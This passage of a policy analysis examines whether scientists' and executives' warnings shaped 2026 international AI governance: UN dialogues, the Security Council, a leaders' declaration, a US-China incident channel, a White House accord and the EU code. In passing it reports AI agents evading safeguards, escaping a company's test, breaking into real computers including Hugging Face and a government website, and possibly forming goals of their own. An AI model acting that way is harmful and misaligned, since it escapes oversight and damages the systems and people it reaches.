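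The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary two months later. The UN's short description of it, in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
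- Governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to cooperate.

That description mentions neither the panel nor loss of control, but two of the four areas resemble the panel's report. The panel had argued that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence AI's development as well as unequal access, and the co-chairs wrote something very similar. But governments already wanted more capacity. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before Geneva, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs would probably have stressed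 capacity even if the panel had never met.

Governments also acted on child safety before the panel's report came out. In mid-June, two weeks before the report, the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, adopted a declaration on protecting minors online. It included chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age. The panel then reported on the dangers of chatbots for young people, and Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva.

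The best evidence that the report mattered comes from a private discussion among policy specialists on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised. Participants thought international forums were converging on a shared list of AI risks, partly because of the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. They also thought the panel had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others complained that the discussions in Geneva had been abstract. The remarks are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether a negotiator or an academic made them. They concern what people discuss, and nobody claimed that a government had changed a policy.

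### The Security Council after September

The UN Security Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution or formal statement on AI since Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Delangue briefed it. Its only visible new step is a procedural one, the creation of an Informal Expert Group on emerging threats. Latvia, which held the presidency in November, set up the group with Greece, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. The group was due to meet for the first time that month. Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, said the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this was the General Assembly's job.

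An expert group could give the Council some of the regular technical advice that the Center on International Cooperation had said the Council lacked. There is no public sign that Latvia took the idea from the Center, and as a small country chairing the Council for one month, it had its own reasons to set up something that would outlast its term.

The Council's next debate also moved away from the September witnesses' testimony about AI agents that escape from a company's test, a subject unfamiliar to the Council. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) describes the debate as being about the effect of AI and uncrewed systems on wars, mediation and peacekeeping, which the Council is familiar with.

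### The leaders' declaration

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders backing it, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) lists 21 countries. The numbers probably differ because Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission rather than as the leader of a country.

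The leaders want developers to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI passes capability thresholds, which they did not specify. They did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. Stubb said he would like something similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Enikos' *AI: 22 χώρες ζητούν να παραμείνει «υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο»* (2026). He preferred to leave its link to the UN undecided so that nobody would reject the idea for that reason alone.

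This declaration passes the test better than anything adopted in Geneva. Its signatories cited warnings from scientists and technology executives, as well as AI systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real computers, and they named the attack on Hugging Face. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* notes that the UN panel released its brief on that attack the same day as the declaration. The leaders had therefore almost certainly settled their text before they could read the brief.

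The leaders probably acted in September because of the summer's incidents, but the measures they asked for seem to have come mostly from experts. Researchers had recommended independent evaluation and incident reporting well before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

Most of the signatories lead countries that use frontier models but do not build them, so they would share in the damage from a failure but have little control over the developers. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

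Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, endorsed the witnesses' warning in the Security Council two days later. The witnesses in the chamber could not have prompted the main plan he announced, for the G20, because his prime minister had set it out the day before he spoke, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their earlier public warnings might have prompted it. Miliband drew directly on the companies' own words when he said that they had offered to let governments see what they were doing, and that both sides should follow through.

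### Washington and Beijing

After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a separate channel for dealing with AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*).

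The Security Council's witnesses did not bring about the channel between Washington and Beijing. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), published two days before the Council met, reports that Chinese and American officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who helped prepare the summit, explained the channel beforehand by saying that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

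That is a participant's account, and it gives the incidents more weight than the testimony. A government can also accept that an incident is important without accepting the scientists' interpretation of it. On the day the UN panel argued that training methods could give agents goals of their own, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that company management, not OpenAI's agents, was to blame for the Hugging Face breach.

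Rivalry helps explain why the two countries agreed on so little. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and that the summit's limited results may be near the most the relationship allows. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who said that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system.

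Experts could have more influence on those details than they had on the decision to talk, because writing a workable threshold for using a hotline requires more knowledge of AI than agreeing to set one up.

In November, Bessent said that the US and China now had an AI dialogue and that he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In the remarks the Russian agency quoted, he did not say whether the round promised for that month had taken place.

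### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

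Altman and Amodei had addressed the Security Council six days earlier, and researchers had asked for outside auditors for years, but the president's previous decisions suggest that the witnesses had not persuaded him. On 2 June he signed an executive order that, according to Tanner and colleagues, lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release and expressly rules out licensing. He signed it before the UN panel had published anything and before the attack on Hugging Face.

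The accord fits this policy, so expert testimony does not explain why the accord is voluntary. The summer's incidents are a likely reason it was signed in September, because they had put the companies under pressure to show some restraint. Signing also served the companies' own interests, since a promise to police themselves is less burdensome than oversight by a regulator.

### The EU's code of practice

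Experts had much more direct influence on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because the European Commission appointed independent specialists to lead the drafting. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the working groups. One of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, had been the lead writer of the January 2025 International AI Safety Report.

The code lists four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The International AI Safety Report covers the same risks, but the code's drafters may have taken the list from elsewhere. The preamble to the AI Act mentions weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, and the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim version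 of the report was published. The overlap in people is therefore a better sign of the report's influence than the overlap in subjects.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, must show this another way. The code matters in practice only because legislators had already imposed the underlying duties, before any of the experts began drafting it and before the 2026 incidents.

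### The case for national rules

The day before the Security Council heard its witnesses, Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reported. He said that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, and that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. The witnesses' testimony the next day did not change this position, which Kratsios repeated in the Council chamber.

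There are good arguments for relying on national governments, whatever one thinks of Trump's motives. Elected governments answer to their voters, and their regulators can go to court. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US could regulate them without a treaty, as it did in June when it made Anthropic disable two models. An international regulator would need the consent of rival states. Getting it might take years, and by then the models it was meant to regulate would be out of date. If it chose a bad standard, every country would have to follow it, whereas countries with different rules can learn from one another's mistakes.

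The argument is weakest when harm crosses a border. With more experts, Australia might have noticed sooner that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website, but it could not have supervised the test the agent was running in. National rules protect other countries from American models only if the United States imposes them.

Washington partly accepts that countries cannot deal with AI failures alone, since an incident channel with China would otherwise make no sense. It objects to a body that could tell it what to do, but it signs international agreements when it likes their content. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier and wants to base in Shanghai. Competition between the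 United States and China for partners explains the statement and the agreement better than any scientific report does.

### Who gets access to AI?

Many developing countries object instead that rich countries want to discuss frontier risks before poorer ones have the means to use or regulate ordinary AI. Before the Geneva meeting, *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) said that policymakers in Asia were struggling just to keep up with foreign technology. It argued that capacity-building has to come first because safe AI depends on trained regulators, judges, auditors and procurement officials.

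Money is a large part of the dispute. In Geneva, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026*, 2026). India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, raised the subject again at the Security Council on 24 November, complaining of "technology denial" through export controls and licensing, according to ETV Bharat's Malayalam edition. He said that countries of the global South should not be merely consumers with no say in how AI develops.

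In November, a General Assembly committee backed the same concern by approving a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The resolution calls for wider access for developing countries and warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. Western governments particularly disliked the passages on sharing technology, but this account relies on a Russian diplomat, who dismissed their reasons as tricks. States could have voted in favour to support wider access, to support Russia or simply to oppose Washington. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

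Scientists did pay attention to developing countries. The UN panel reported that fewer than a third of them have a national AI strategy, and it described the concentration of computing power at length. Governments mostly took from its report the points that supported their existing views. Those that wanted investment cited the divide between countries, while those that worried about frontier models could cite the chapters on control.

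The two agendas also overlap in practice. A ministry with nobody able to test a model cannot find out whether it gives patients bad advice or helps hackers. The leaders behind the September declaration seem to have recognised this, because they asked for scientific expertise and trusted evaluators in every region.

### Preparing for New York

The second Global Dialogue will meet on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the president of the General Assembly appointed the dialogue's co-chairs on 16 October. They are Mutryce Agatha Williams, ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, ambassador of South Korea.

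The new co-chairs of the Global Dialogue on AI have a harder task than the first co-chairs, who could summarise the discussion in their own words. This time, governments must agree on the common understandings meant for the Global Digital Compact's review in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that the new co-chairs use the UN panel's work as a "scientific compass" when they choose themes and plan the consultations. It also quotes the first co-chairs as saying that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

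The New York meeting will be a better test of the panel's influence than the Geneva meeting was, because governments will have had ten months to read the preliminary report and will be negotiating a text. If they adopt the panel's three conditions for loss of control, for example, or cite its findings as a reason for shared incident reports, the source will be easy to trace. An agreement only that AI should benefit everyone would not show influence, since governments could have reached it without the panel's 40 scientists.

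They may have few chances left, since the Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, as Tanner and colleagues note. Guterres wants governments to take no more than a year to develop the framework he called for in Bridgetown, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But his successor takes office on 1 January and will have to decide how hard to press for it.
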